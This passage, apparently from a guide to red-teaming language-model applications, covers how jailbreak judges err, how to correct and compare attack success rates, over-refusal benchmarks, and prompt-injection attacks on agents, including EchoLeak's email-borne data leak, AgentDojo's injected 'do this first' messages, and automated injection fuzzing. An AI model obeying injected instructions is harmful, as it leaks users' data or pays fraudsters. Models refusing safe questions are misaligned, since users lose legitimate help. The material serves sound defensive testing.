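Souly, Lu and colleagues (2024), in *A StrongREJECT for Empty Jailbreaks*, measured how much this matters. They used 17 jailbreak methods on 60 forbidden requests and collected 1,361 replies from four models. Five people rated each reply from 0 (harmless) to 1 (fully jailbroken), and the median rating served as the correct score. Souly and colleagues then had nine automated judges score the same replies; six of the judges appear below. The last column compares each judge's ranking of the jailbreak methods with the human ranking, where 1 means the same order and −1 the reverse.

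| Judge | How it works | Average error | Match with human ranking |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal keywords | Looks for stock phrases | +0.48 | −0.39 |
| Refusal prompt | Asks a model whether the target refused | +0.35 | −0.29 |
| PAIR's judge | Asks a model how far the reply breaks ethical, legal or safety guidelines | +0.15 | 0.25 |
| OpenAI's moderation classifier | Flags harmful content | −0.16 | −0.10 |
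| HarmBench | A classifier trained to recognise successful attacks | +0.01 | 0.82 |
| StrongREJECT | Asks a model to score the reply against a rubric | +0.01 | 0.85 |

Keyword matching overstated success by almost half the scale. It also misranked some of the jailbreaks, so a researcher who used it to choose the best attack could easily have picked one of the worst.

StrongREJECT, the judge that Souly and colleagues designed, asks a language model three questions about each reply. Did the target refuse? How specific is the answer? How convincing is it? The score is

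$$\text{score}=(1-\text{refused})\times\frac{\text{specific}+\text{convincing}}{2}$$

where "refused" is 0 or 1 and the other two ratings run from 0 to 1. A reply that doesn't refuse but is only half specific (0.5) and barely convincing (0.25) scores 0.375. A refusal scores 0, and so does an answer with no useful content.

Jailbreaks tend to make models less capable, so many replies comply without being useful. An earlier paper reported that translating requests into Scots Gaelic worked on GPT-4 43% of the time, but when Souly and colleagues tried it, most of the replies were vague or incoherent. They tested whether jailbreaks reduce capability using Dolphin, a model trained to answer anything, so that a jailbreak could affect only the quality of its answers. The jailbreaks that were best at stopping other models from refusing tended to make Dolphin's answers worse and to lower GPT-4o's scores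 on ordinary multiple-choice questions.

A red team should therefore decide in advance whether it is testing if the model will agree to a harmful request or if it will give useful help. The difference matters a lot to a developer worried about weapons. The shop would be embarrassed by a chatbot that agreed to help build a bomb, even if its instructions were nonsense.

### When the attack misleads the judge

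Trained classifiers are fast and cheap, but they can miss harmful replies when an attack changes the style. Eiras, Zemour and colleagues (2025), in *Know Thy Judge*, tested four classifiers on 100 replies, half of them harmful. WildGuard did best, missing 2% of the harmful replies and wrongly flagging 12% of the harmless ones. Then a language model rewrote the replies as stories, and a human annotator confirmed that the rewriting had not changed which ones were harmful. The share of harmful replies missed rose from 2% to 12% for WildGuard and from 12% to 36% for HarmBench's classifier. When Eiras and colleagues put harmless text before and after each reply, WildGuard missed every harmful one. With only 50 harmful replies, the percentages are rough, but the increase is worrying because many jailbreaks ask for a story.

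General language models can make the same mistake. In *The Missing Compliance Class*, Bin Safi (2026) gave eight of them the same replies and the same instructions to label each one as a refusal, an evasion, compliance or gibberish. On 900 replies from one target, the share labelled as compliance ranged from 1.0% to 24.8%, depending only on the judge.

The lowest figures came from small models with 8 or 9 billion parameters, which researchers often choose because they run on a single graphics card. These models mostly labelled harmful answers as evasions. The instructions described an evasion as a reply that turns to fiction, role-play or general education without giving harmful detail, but many of the attacks had requested harmful detail in those forms. The small models seem to have judged the answers by their form even when they contained harmful detail.

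Measuring agreement with a reference judge, a common check, would not have caught this. When judging replies from a second target, Llama 3.1 8B never used the compliance label, yet it agreed with Bin Safi's reference judge 78.0% of the time. About 72% of the replies were refusals, so a judge that labelled everything a refusal would have done nearly as well. Bin Safi recommends publishing how many times each judge used each label, which takes no extra work. A count of 180 evasions and no compliance, for example, would show that a judge needs a second look.

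*A Coin Flip for Safety* (2026) compared four judges with human ratings of 6,642 replies to attacks and found that the judges were only slightly better than chance. For one judge, moving the threshold between safe and harmful hardly helped. Combining judges didn't help much either, because on some kinds of request nearly all of them gave the same wrong verdict.

But people rated only replies that another automated judge had already flagged as harmful. This left out most of the plain refusals, which any judge would get right. The result applies to doubtful cases, not to judges' accuracy on everything a target writes. Doubtful cases matter a great deal for attacks that collect them, such as Best-of-N, which makes many small random changes to a prompt and keeps the reply that a judge rates most harmful. It used up to 10,000 tries per request. In one comparison, it had the highest success rate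 of the attacks tested, but the lowest after *A Coin Flip for Safety* corrected for false alarms.

Human judges are slower and don't always agree. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past* (2025), two safety experts labelled 270 replies and reached an agreement of 0.69 on the scale where 0 is chance, compared with 0.32 among Anthropic's reviewers and crowdworkers in 2022. The automated judge missed 26 replies that the experts considered harmful, usually because the harm was subtle. *LLM Judges Inconsistently Disagree Across Safety Criteria and Harm Categories* (2026) found that model judges were generally poor at spotting unsafe advice in regulated fields such as finance, and better with explicit violence. Insults and stereotypes are also difficult to judge because people may disagree about what counts as harm ("How the method changes when the concern is social harm").

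### Four votes out of five

A panel can reduce the influence of any one judge. In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) used the open-source tool HackAgent to attack three Anthropic models with 7,826 harmful requests. A fast automated scorer guided the attacks and flagged apparent successes. Five models, each from a different company, then judged each flagged reply, and Franco counted it as a success only if at least four agreed.

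The panel rejected many of the flagged replies, confirming only 15.5% of those from PAIR attacks on Claude Opus 4.8. The judges also differed in strictness. GPT-6 Astra Pro confirmed 66.5% of all flagged replies, while Gemini 3.8 Flash confirmed 20.0%. Because Gemini rejected so many, more than half of the confirmed successes must have had the votes of all four other judges.

Franco kept every vote, so the results can be recalculated under other rules. These figures pool the results of two attacks used on all three models, TAP and PAP. PAP rewrites each request once, using human persuasion techniques.

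| Votes required | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| At least 1 | 10.39% | 4.45% | 9.91% |
| At least 2 | 9.91% | 4.13% | 9.75% |
| At least 3 | 8.68% | 3.53% | 9.35% |
| At least 4 | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| All 5 | 1.37% | 0.82% | 4.11% |

Fable 5 is the most robust under every voting rule. Whether Opus 4.8 or Fable 5.1 is the weakest depends on how many votes are required for a success, so any report of that comparison should state the rule. Franco also attacked Fable 5.1 in a later round with a newer attacker model, which further weakens the comparison.

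A panel of this kind can only remove false alarms. The judges never saw replies that the first scorer had passed as harmless, so any successful attacks among those were missed. To find them, a red team also has to send the panel a random sample of unflagged replies.

Franco read a sample of Fable 5.1's unanimously confirmed replies to PAP and found that about a fifth began by refusing, warning or taking an educational tone. One declined to help with emotional abuse but then listed the manipulation tactics as things "to recognise". A keyword search would have recorded a refusal, and a person who read only the first lines might have done the same.

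### Scoring the request and the reply separately

A yes-or-no verdict also treats a trivial failure and a disastrous one alike. Oathout, Rodriguez and Masciangioli (2026), in *How to Red Team an AI Model for Cyber Misuse*, describe how the data company Scale AI grades severity. Its reviewers give each conversation two scores:

- **What the user asked for.** Reviewers score this from the prompt alone, before they read the reply. A harmless answer would make the request look innocent, and a dangerous answer would make the same request look malicious.
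- **How much the reply helped.** Reviewers ask what the user would still need in order to do harm. Someone with an explanation still has to write the code, while someone with working code only has to choose a target.

The two scores together determine whether a failure is critical, high or medium. If the model supplies a working attack tool, the failure is medium when the user asked for help checking their own code, but critical when the user named a victim. Scoring only the reply would miss this difference, and scoring only the topic would give a student's question about ransomware the same score as a request to write it.

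Scale AI scores the whole conversation, because an attacker can split a harmful task into innocent-looking pieces. The shop could use a similar scheme. An undeserved five-pound refund is a minor failure if the customer made an honest mistake, but a serious one if the email contains a hidden instruction that anyone could copy.

### Correcting a rate for the judge's mistakes

If a red team knows how often its judge errs, it can estimate the true success rate. Sensitivity is the share of real successes that the judge recognises. Specificity is the share of failures that it correctly rejects. The judge's count includes the real successes it catches and the failures it wrongly accepts, so

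$$\text{observed}=\text{sensitivity}\times\text{true}+(1-\text{specificity})\times(1-\text{true})$$

Solving for the true rate gives a correction that epidemiologists have used since 1978 for imperfect medical tests:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{observed rate}+\text{specificity}-1}{\text{sensitivity}+\text{specificity}-1}$$

Suppose the judge marks 10% of attacks on the shop as successful, with sensitivity 0.90 and specificity 0.95. The true rate is 0.05 / 0.85, or about 5.9%. In 1,000 attacks, there were about 59 real successes, and the judge correctly marked 53 of them. It also marked 5% of the 941 failures, or 47 attacks, as successes. So even with a quite good judge, nearly half of the 100 attacks marked as successful had actually failed.

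False alarms matter most when real successes are rare, because there are more failures to misjudge. In *Safe in the Future, Dangerous in the Past*, the figures imply that about 195 of the 270 replies were harmful, and that the judge wrongly flagged about 13% of the harmless replies and missed about 13% of the harmful ones. The paper gives the false negative rate as 9.6% because it divides the 26 misses by all 270 replies instead of by the harmful ones. The false alarms had little effect on the measured success rate because most replies were harmful, but the same judge would report a success rate of about 13% for a target that never gave a harmful reply.

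The correction is only as accurate as the estimates of sensitivity and specificity, which come from a sample that people have labelled. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) gives a confidence interval that includes the uncertainty in those estimates. If the shop had measured its judge on 100 harmful and 100 harmless replies, the 95% interval for the true rate would run from 0% to about 10%. An ordinary interval that treated the judge as perfect would run from 8.3% to 12.0% and exclude the corrected estimate of 5.9%. Most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate. If people labelled 1,000 harmless replies instead of 100, the interval would narrow to between 3.3% and 8.8%.

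The correction can also increase the error. It divides by sensitivity + specificity − 1, which is close to zero for a weak judge, so small errors in the estimates become large errors in the result. *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) warns that the correction can also make a comparison of two models less accurate if researchers use a single estimate of the judge's accuracy for both, but the judge reads one model's replies better than the other's.

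### From single attempts to a success rate

Once a judge has labelled each attempt, the red team still has to turn the labels into a rate. Feng, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling*, write ASR@1 for the expected share of goals achieved with one attempt each, and ASR@*N* for the share achieved at least once in *N* attempts. If goal *i* has a chance *p<sub>i</sub>* of success on each independent attempt and there are *K* goals, then

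$$\text{ASR@}N=\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left[1-(1-p_i)^N\right]$$

Suppose an attacker has a 1% chance of achieving each goal per attempt. The chance that 100 attempts at a goal all fail is 0.99<sup>100</sup>, or about 37%, so the attacker achieves about 63% of the goals. If instead one goal in ten has a 10% chance per attempt and the rest can never be achieved, the average chance is still 1%, but the attacker achieves only about 10% of the goals with 100 attempts at each.

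The two applications have the same ASR@1 but need different repairs. In the first, almost any attack will eventually work, so limiting how many emails a stranger can send would help more than fixing any one goal. In the second, the shop should find and fix the vulnerable goal.

A red team therefore needs to know how success chances vary between goals. Feng and colleagues describe this variation with a beta distribution, a flexible curve for probabilities between 0 and 1. From the results of *n* attempts per goal, they predict the rate for a larger number *N*:

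$$\text{ASR@}N\approx 1-(1-\text{ASR@}n)\left(\frac{n}{N}\right)^{\alpha}$$

The value of α comes from fitting the curve to the data, and is small when many goals have almost no chance of success. If attacks achieve 40% of goals within 100 attempts, the formula predicts 76% within 1,000 when α is 0.4, but only 52% when α is 0.1. In tests, predictions of the success rate at 1,000 attempts, based on results from 100, were off by less than two percentage points on average, compared with 12 for a simpler method. The formula implies that every goal is eventually achieved, so with enough attempts it would overestimate the success rate for an application in which some goals cannot be achieved.

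The ranking of two attacks can reverse when each is allowed more attempts. Against GPT-4.1 mini, randomly changing a prompt's text did worse than a trained attacker on the first attempt, but had overtaken it by the fifteenth.

Some people who use success rates care about reliability instead. *The Great Pretender* (2026) counts a goal only if all *k* attempts succeed. In the example where one goal in ten has a 10% chance, two attempts in a row succeed on 0.1% of goals. When every goal has a 1% chance, this falls to 0.01%. An attacker who needs one fraudulent refund can ignore this measure, but someone choosing attacks to rerun after every software update would want ones that work every time.

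A success rate depends on what counts as an attempt. Franco reports confirmed successes as a share of attempts, but one attempt with TAP was a whole search, which could send up to 24 prompts under the settings used, while one attempt with PAP involved a single rewriting. On Opus 4.8, TAP's rate was 8.52% and PAP's was 3.00%. TAP's figure is closer to a rate per goal, so the gap reflects its extra tries as well as the method.

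### When two rates can be compared

In *Comparison requires valid measurement*, Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026) argue that many published comparisons of success rates are unsound. They say the rates have to estimate quantities that it makes sense to compare, and each has to measure its quantity accurately.

Their main example of the first condition is a study that reported success rates of 89% for its own method, Generation Exploitation, and 31% for GCG. Generation Exploitation sampled 392 replies to each request across 49 settings of the target model, and counted a success if the most harmful-looking reply was harmful. GCG had one reply per request. If each reply has a 1% chance of being harmful, at least one of 392 replies will be harmful about 98% of the time. Generation Exploitation could therefore have scored higher just because it had more chances, so the comparison doesn't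 show that it is the better method.

Chouldechova and colleagues then tested how much repetition could achieve alone. They sent 160 requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, 50 times each, with the model set to choose its words very randomly. At least one reply was judged harmful for 83% of the requests. An earlier study of the same requests had reported 31% for a single try without a jailbreak, and 88% for the best of 17 jailbreak methods with about 50 tries. The two studies used different judges, so the 83% and 88% are not exactly comparable. But anyone who proposes a new attack should first show that it works better than repeating the request without a jailbreak.

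The second condition fails if the judge makes different mistakes on different targets. Chouldechova and colleagues imagine two systems on which attacks truly succeed half the time, and a judge that is 80% accurate on each. On the first system, the judge might recognise 90% of the successful attacks and wrongly count 30% of the failed ones as successes, for a measured success rate of 60%. On the second, it might recognise 76% and wrongly count 16%, for a measured rate of 46%. The second system looks much safer, but the whole difference comes from the judge. A research group testing attacks had already noticed that its judges often mistook a particular safe behaviour of Claude 2.1 for a harmful one, but rarely made this mistake with other models.

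The requests can be faulty too. Chouldechova and colleagues found that only one of ten supposedly forbidden requests about political activities in one collection clearly broke OpenAI's policy. A model that answers the other nine isn't necessarily unsafe. In Bin Safi's experiment, the share of replies that were not refusals differed by 15.3 percentage points between two popular collections of requests, even though the target, attacks and judge were the same.

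Refusals make success rates harder to interpret, because an empty reply can't be harmful. Franco found that Opus 4.8 gave some reply to 91.0% of the attacks in the table of votes, and Fable 5 to only 56.1%. Among the attacks that drew a reply, TAP succeeded about equally often, at 10.1% on Opus 4.8 and 9.7% on Fable 5. Franco concludes that Fable 5's advantage against TAP came mostly from declining to answer. This is plausible, but the two models answered different sets of prompts, so comparing only the answered attacks isn't quite like for like either. For the shop, the rate over all attacks is more useful, since an empty reply also stops a fraudster.

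Before comparing two versions of its assistant, the shop should set the goals, the attacker's access, the number of attempts and the rule for counting a success, and keep them the same for both. It should also compare the judge's verdicts with human verdicts separately for each version. If the new version writes longer or more apologetic replies, an earlier estimate of the judge's accuracy may no longer apply.

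### Uncertainty, cost and variety

Even with a perfect judge, a small test leaves a lot of uncertainty. Souly and colleagues calculate that their 313 requests can measure an average score to within about 0.05, with 90% confidence. A result of zero is especially easy to misread, because if 100 independent attacks on the shop all fail, the true success rate could still be as high as 3%.

Repeating a test on the same goals adds less information than testing new ones. Morasso, Halimi and colleagues (2026), in *Persona-Conditioned Adversarial Prompting (PCAP)*, extended TAP by giving the attacker model different identities, such as a curious student or a malicious hacker. They ran it three times on 50 goals and report a success rate of 97.3%, with an interval of 93.3% to 99.0%. That interval is as wide as one from 150 independent trials, but there were only 50 different goals, and an interval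 based on 50 would start at about 88%. The same model was also both target and judge, and its agreement with one human annotator was 0.65.

Morasso and colleagues also report how many prompts each method sent and how many succeeded, so the methods' efficiency can be compared. With Llama 3.3 70B as the attacker model, TAP sent about 78 prompts for every success and PCAP about 30. With the smaller Granite 3.3 8B, TAP sent about 35 and PCAP about 85, although PCAP still achieved more goals. Which method is more efficient therefore depends on whether the shop wants many working attacks or just one against each goal.

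The cost of a first success is closer to what a real attacker would care about. Just over half of TAP's successes against both Fable models came in the first of three rounds, so the extra rounds added relatively little. The Anvil evaluation focuses on the cost of breaking a model ("Human and automated red teams compared"). A red team should also report how many goals it never achieved and the budget at which it gave up, because averaging only the successful searches would make a resistant target look cheap to break.

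A low average can also hide a serious weakness. Fable 5.1's overall attack success rate under TAP and PAP was 8.19%, but it was 45.6% on requests about psychological manipulation. Opus 4.8 did worst on phishing and ransomware, at 26.7%, where Fable 5.1 had no confirmed failures. If a red team publishes only the average, a company can't tell which model suits its business. For the same reason, a hundred successful prompts that use one trick should count as a single finding when the company decides what to repair.

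### Refusing too much

An assistant that refuses every request is useless, but its attack success rate is zero. A red team that measures only successful attacks will therefore reward over-refusal, which means refusing legitimate requests.

*XSTest* (Röttger, Kirk and colleagues, 2023) contains 250 safe questions that resemble dangerous ones. Some use an alarming word in a harmless sense, such as killing time at an airport. Others ask about violence in a video game, the definition of a crime or the private details of a fictional character. The test also includes 200 unsafe questions with similar wording, such as how to kill a person instead of a computer process. These are needed because a model that answers everything would get a perfect score on the safe questions.

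Röttger and colleagues read the replies themselves and sorted them into full compliance, full refusal and partial refusal, in which a model refuses and then answers anyway, or answers and then refuses. At least two of them labelled each reply, and they agreed on more than 93% of replies for each model. People can agree much more easily on whether a model refused than on whether its answer was harmful.

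| Model, all from 2023 | Safe questions fully refused | Partly refused |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 with its original system prompt | 38% | 21.6% |
| Llama 2 without a system prompt | 14% | 15.6% |
| Mistral 7B without a safety prompt | 0.8% | 0.8% |
| Mistral 7B with a safety prompt | 9.6% | 9.2% |
| GPT-4 | 6.4% | 2% |

The models are old, but the effect of the system prompt still matters to the shop, because the shop writes that prompt. Without a safety prompt, Mistral's model answered nearly every safe question but also complied with very unsafe ones. Adding the prompt reduced the unsafe answers but made the model refuse some safe questions. Röttger and colleagues think the models were reacting to particular words. Llama 2, for instance, declined to help a user beat their partner at checkers.

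XSTest's questions are each a single sentence, and none are about refunds. They have also been public since 2023, so newer models may have learned to answer them. Oathout and colleagues describe a method that is easier to adapt. The tester writes about one topic in four ways and checks that the model becomes more cautious as the risk rises. For the shop, the first version could be a polite request for a refund that the policy allows, and the second could be an angry request that the policy also allows. The third could leave out the order number, and the fourth could contain a hidden instruction to ignore the policy. The assistant should refund the first two customers, ask the third for the order number and refuse the fourth.

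## Testing the whole application for security vulnerabilities

A shop's model can refuse every request for bomb-making instructions and still issue fraudulent refunds. Whether an instruction to refund £40 is harmless or fraudulent can depend on whether it comes from a manager or a stranger. To tell the difference, the application needs reliable information about who is asking, what they ordered and whether they returned the goods, but much of the model's information about these things comes from text the customer wrote.

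### When the model is not the weak point

Microsoft's red team had tested more than 100 AI products by October 2024. *Lessons From Red Teaming 100 Generative AI Products* (Bullwinkel, Minnich and colleagues, 2025) warns that an attack developed on a model alone may not work on the finished product, and testers who look only at the model will miss flaws in the databases, filters and ordinary software around it.

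In one operation, the team used prompt injections in a language with little training data to identify the application's internal functions. It then hid instructions in data to make the application write a script that called those functions. The team ran the script to extract private user data. The testers wrote all the injections by hand. Another product, which processed videos, had a vulnerability that had little to do with its AI. The product used an outdated version of FFmpeg, a common video program, and a specially made video file could make it send requests to Microsoft's internal resources. Safety training would not have fixed this. The developers updated FFmpeg and cut it off from the network.

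Bullwinkel and colleagues advise developers to assume that a model that receives untrusted text can produce any output and reveal any private information in its input. A red team that accepts this will spend less time testing whether the model can be fooled and more testing what the rest of the software would do with the worst possible output.

EchoLeak, a flaw in Microsoft 365 Copilot, shows how much an application's security can depend on the software around the model. Copilot is an office assistant that can read a user's emails and files. *EchoLeak* (Reddy and Gujral, 2025) describes the attack, which researchers at Aim Security developed in January 2025. An outsider sends an employee an email containing instructions for Copilot. Later, the employee asks Copilot an ordinary question, and Copilot retrieves the email along with internal documents. Its answer includes an image whose web address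 contains confidential data. The employee's software tries to load the image, which sends the data to the attacker without the employee clicking on anything.

Three defences should have prevented this. Microsoft had a classifier for injected instructions, but the email passed because it read like normal business correspondence. A filter removed links to outside sites from Copilot's answers, but it missed one way of writing them. The browser would load images only from approved sites, but one approved Microsoft service would fetch content from any address it received.

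Microsoft fixed the Copilot flaw on its own servers in May 2025, before the public disclosure in June, and found no evidence that anyone had exploited it. Reddy and Gujral call it the first known case of prompt injection causing a concrete data leak from a product in use, although the only known leaks were researchers' demonstrations. The data leaked through the window that displayed Copilot's answers. Copilot couldn't send email by itself, so a red team that had only listed its tools might have concluded that it couldn't send data out.

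### Mapping the shop assistant

OWASP's *GenAI Red Teaming Manual Version 1.0* (2026), which appeared in October, divides a test into eight phases. NeuralTrust (2026), a security company that contributed to the manual, explained the phases when the draft came out for comment in July. They would apply to the shop roughly as follows:

| Phase | What the shop's red team would do |
|---|---|
| Planning and scoping | Agree on goals, test accounts and what is off limits |
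| Reconnaissance | Work out what an outsider could learn, such as the model family from the way it refuses |
| Surface mapping | Mark every place where outside text enters, and what protects it |
| Exploitation | Send the emails and chat messages |
| Persistence and escalation | Check whether an attack survives into the next session or reaches forbidden actions |
| Impact assessment | Work out how much money or data one successful email could cost |
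| Reporting | Give success rates and false alarms in a form that others can reproduce |
| Remediation | Write a detection rule for each attack that worked, and rerun the attack after every update |

Bullwinkel and colleagues recommend starting from the damage an attack could do and working backwards to the ways of causing it. For the shop, that means listing its assets before writing any attacks, which is the fourth phase. The assets include the money the assistant can refund, customers' addresses and order histories, and the trust customers place in emails from the shop. The accuracy of the assistant's summaries is also an asset, because staff rely on them.

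The next step is to mark where text written by outsiders enters the application. Emails, chat messages and product reviews are obvious examples, but delivery notes and the names on orders are easier to overlook because they reach the model through the order lookup, which looks like an internal source.

Greshake and colleagues, who introduced indirect prompt injection in 2023, classified attacks by how the malicious text reaches the application. An attacker can leave the text where the application will retrieve it, send it directly, or trick a user into pasting it in. An attacker can also split the text, so that a short first instruction leads the model to a longer one stored elsewhere. In the shop, an email could direct the assistant to a product review that contains the rest of the attack.

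Their experiments showed two more things to add to the map. Bing Chat ended the conversation when a user typed in certain jailbreaks, but it followed the same kind of text when it came from a web page. A filter on what users type in the chat window therefore doesn't protect against attacks that arrive in the inbox. They also built a test application with a memory, where an injection made the model save part of the attack. After a reset, the application behaved normally until the user asked about the last conversation, when the saved text compromised it again. If the shop's assistant keeps notes on customers, those notes belong on the map as well.

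The third list is of permissions. For each tool, the red team writes down what the assistant can do with it today and what its job requires:

| Tool | What the assistant can do | What its job requires |
|---|---|---|
| Order lookup | Read any customer's orders | Read the orders of the customer it is dealing with |
| Refunds | Refund any order in full | Refund orders that the returns policy covers |
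| Outgoing email | Write to any address | Reply to the address on the order |
| Display of answers | Show images and links from any website | Show text and links to the shop's own site |

The last row is there because of EchoLeak. Most developers wouldn't call the display a tool, but it can send data outside the organization.

The red team can now write its attack goals, each of which connects an entry point to an asset:

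- An email from a stranger leads to a refund that the returns policy doesn't cover.
- A delivery note leads the assistant to email one customer's address to another.
- A product review leads the assistant to send customers to a fake copy of the shop's website.
- An email leads the assistant to leave somebody else's complaint out of the morning summary.

These goals are specific enough to test, and a program can check most of them.

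### One harmless email

Take the first goal. The red team sets up a copy of the application with invented customers and a dummy payment system. One of the invented customers has an order that is too old to return, so any refund on it is a failure. The test then has six steps:

1. **Check that the attack is possible.** A tester with staff rights asks the assistant openly to refund the order. If it can't, perhaps because the tool is broken, a failed attack would prove nothing. The AgentDojo test described below includes the same check, as *Assessing Automated Prompt Injection Attacks in Agentic Environments* (2026) explains.
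2. **Run the task without an attack.** The tester puts an ordinary complaint about the order in the inbox and asks for a summary of the morning's mail. The summary should be accurate and the payment log should stay empty.
3. **Add the test instruction.** The tester restores the original data and sends the same complaint, now with a sentence instructing the assistant to refund the order. The instruction is harmless because the order, the customer and the money are all invented.
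4. **Ask for the summary again.** The request is the same as in the second step. The employee in this scenario has done nothing wrong.
5. **Compare the records.** A program compares the payment log from before and after, and reports any refund on the order. It also reports any other change, such as an outgoing email, in case the assistant did something that nobody had predicted.
6. **Repeat.** The tester restores the data and runs the test another 49 times, since the model's behaviour varies.

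If none of the 50 runs produces a refund, the true rate could still be as high as about 6%. The red team should then try other wordings and put the instruction in a delivery note instead.

It also helps to record how far each attack got. The assistant may have ignored the instruction, or it may have called the refund tool and received an error. Both count as failed attacks, but in the second case the assistant followed the fraudster's instruction and only the error prevented a loss.

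### Separate scores for usefulness and security

An assistant that never read email would always pass this test, but it would not be useful, so *AgentDojo* (Debenedetti, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) scores usefulness and security separately. It simulates four workplaces in which an agent uses tools on realistic data, some of which an attacker controls. These are an office with email and a calendar, a Slack messaging account, a travel agency and a bank.

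Each workplace has a list of user tasks, such as paying a bill, and a list of attacker's goals, such as sending money to the attacker. AgentDojo pairs every task with every goal in the same workplace. For the office, Slack, travel and banking, in that order, this gives

$$40\times 6+21\times 5+20\times 7+16\times 9=629$$

security tests. Debenedetti and colleagues report three scores:

- **Benign utility** is the share of user tasks that the agent completes when there is no attack.
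- **Utility under attack** is the share of the 629 pairs in which the agent completes the user's task and does nothing harmful.
- **Targeted attack success rate** is the share of the pairs in which the attacker achieves the goal.

The last two rates don't have to add up to 100%, because an injection can also disrupt an agent so much that it does neither the user's task nor the attacker's. An attack that only stops the shop's assistant from answering customers is still a problem for the shop.

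Programs calculate all three scores by inspecting the simulated inbox, bank account and so on after each run. Debenedetti and colleagues chose this over a model judge partly because a judge would also have to read the injected text, and an effective injection might take over the judge too.

The main attack was a message telling the agent that it had to do something important before the user's task. It succeeded in 45.8% of tests against GPT-4o. Addressing the model and the user by their correct names raised this only to 47.7%, but getting either name wrong cut it to about 23%. An attacker who doesn't know the names would therefore do better to leave them out than to guess. The success rate varied widely between workplaces and reached 92% for Slack, probably because attackers controlled much of what the agent read there.

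More capable models tended to be easier to attack. Debenedetti and colleagues suggest that weaker models often failed to carry out the attacker's goal even when they tried. Later contests on agents found no such simple relationship. The models in the AgentDojo paper are all from 2024, so their scores are mainly of historical interest. The benchmark's design has remained more useful, and several of the attack methods in this section and earlier ones have been tested on AgentDojo or a similar benchmark.

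Measuring both qualities shows whether a defence makes the agent less useful. One defence in the study, a classifier that stopped the agent whenever it detected an injection, blocked most attacks but raised so many false alarms that the agent completed far fewer ordinary tasks. Another defence repeated the user's request after every tool call. This worked fairly well and even made the agent more useful, but Debenedetti and colleagues doubt that it would work against an attacker who knew about it, since the attacker could add an instruction to ignore whatever came next.

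### Limits that the model cannot override

With the study's most effective defence, the agent selected the tools that the user's request required before it read any outside data, and the software switched off the rest. Only 7.5% of attacks then succeeded. The defence hardly relied on the model's ability to recognise an attack. If an employee asks the shop's assistant to summarise the mail, the assistant needs only a tool for reading emails. The model may still try to follow an injected instruction to pay a refund, but it has no refund tool to call.

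Having the agent choose its tools in advance doesn't always work. In 17% of AgentDojo's tests, the tools for the user's task were also enough for the attack. The same would happen in the shop if an employee asked the assistant to deal with the refund requests in the inbox. The refund tool would have to be on, and the fraudster's email would be one of the requests. Debenedetti and colleagues describe two other gaps. An agent can't choose its tools in advance if it has to read something to find out what to do. And if it keeps its memory between tasks, an attacker can inject an instruction to wait for a task that comes with the right tools.

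The shop can close much of this gap by taking refund decisions away from the model. The assistant would only propose a refund. The payment software would then look up the order, check the date and confirm that the warehouse had scanned the returned parcel. It would pay only if every check passed, and only to the card the customer had used. For exceptions, such as goods that arrived broken and aren't worth returning, an employee would have to approve the payment on a separate screen.

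By comparison, training the model to resist injections might reduce the success rate to one email in a thousand, which would be an excellent result. Fraudsters who sent 2,000 emails would still have about an 86% chance of getting at least one refund, if the attempts were independent.

With the check in the payment software, an order without a returned parcel won't qualify for a refund, no matter how many emails fool the model. The check removes the flaw, at least for this way of getting the money, whereas training only makes it rarer.

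The check works only if its information comes from a source the attacker can't alter. If the payment software relied on the assistant to confirm that a parcel had arrived, the fraudster would only have to convince the assistant. The software should likewise establish identity from a login, never from a message like the one GPT-Red sent to the vending machine.

Red teamers should also test the limit directly. They can bypass the model and send the payment software forged requests for orders that don't qualify, for amounts larger than the price, and for the same order twice. This is an ordinary software test whose results don't change from one run to the next.

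Some attacks don't require the agent to do anything forbidden. Debenedetti and colleagues give the example of a hotel listing with instructions that make the agent recommend that hotel. In the shop, the equivalent is the email that gets somebody else's complaint left out of the summary. Writing the summary is the assistant's job, so the shop can't block this attack by withdrawing a permission. Against such attacks, it still depends on the model's resistance, on filters and on employees who occasionally check the inbox themselves.

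### Programs that attack agents

So far, a person has chosen the wording and position of each injection. Wang, Siu and colleagues (2025), in *AgentVigil*, automated the wording. They originally called the system *AgentXploit*. It uses fuzzing, like GPTFuzzer ("Automated search for prompts that break a model"), but the attacker can write only into outside data and learns only whether each attack succeeded. The loop has five steps:

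1. Start with a collection of injection templates that have blanks for the user's task and the attacker's goal.
2. Choose a template that has scored well, with a bonus for ones that the search has rarely tried.
3. Have a small language model shorten, expand, rephrase or imitate it, or combine it with another template.
4. Try the new version on a sample of tasks.
5. Score it by the share of tasks on which it worked, plus a bonus for any task on which every earlier version had failed. Add it to the collection and return to the second step.

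The yes-or-no results from dozens of tasks add up to a graded score, and the bonus in the last step directs the search toward tasks where attacks have not yet succeeded.

When the agent ran on o3-mini, AgentDojo's handwritten attacks succeeded on 38% of the benchmark's tasks. Wang and colleagues' starting collection of templates reached 63%, and ten rounds of fuzzing raised this to 71%, so most of the improvement came from collecting better templates before the search began. The results also depended heavily on the model. When Wang and colleagues tried their best five templates on new tasks and other models, the templates succeeded 19% of the time on GPT-4o and 4% on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, less often than the handwritten attacks (25% and 8%). The shop should run a search like this against the model it rents, and run it again if it changes models.

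One of their demonstrations closely resembled the shop. On a local copy of a shopping website, they posted a customer review that contained an injection. A user asked an agent to find a screen protector and list the reviewers who had mentioned fingerprints. The agent read the review and went to a web address the attacker had chosen.

AgentDojo has marked places for the injected text, but a real application doesn't. Syros, Kerschbaumer and colleagues (2026), in *MUZZLE*, built a system that finds the places itself. It attacks web agents, which operate a browser on a user's behalf, in a closed network of simulated websites:

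1. The system runs the agent on an ordinary task and records everything the agent's model receives. It also runs the attacker's goal as an ordinary task, to learn which steps are involved.
2. A language model ranks the parts of each web page, such as comments and titles, by how likely the agent is to read them, whether an outsider could write there and how much text would fit.
3. The system puts a placeholder in the best position and runs the task again, to find out exactly where the text will appear in the model's input.
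4. It tries different wordings on that single step, which is much faster than running the whole task each time.
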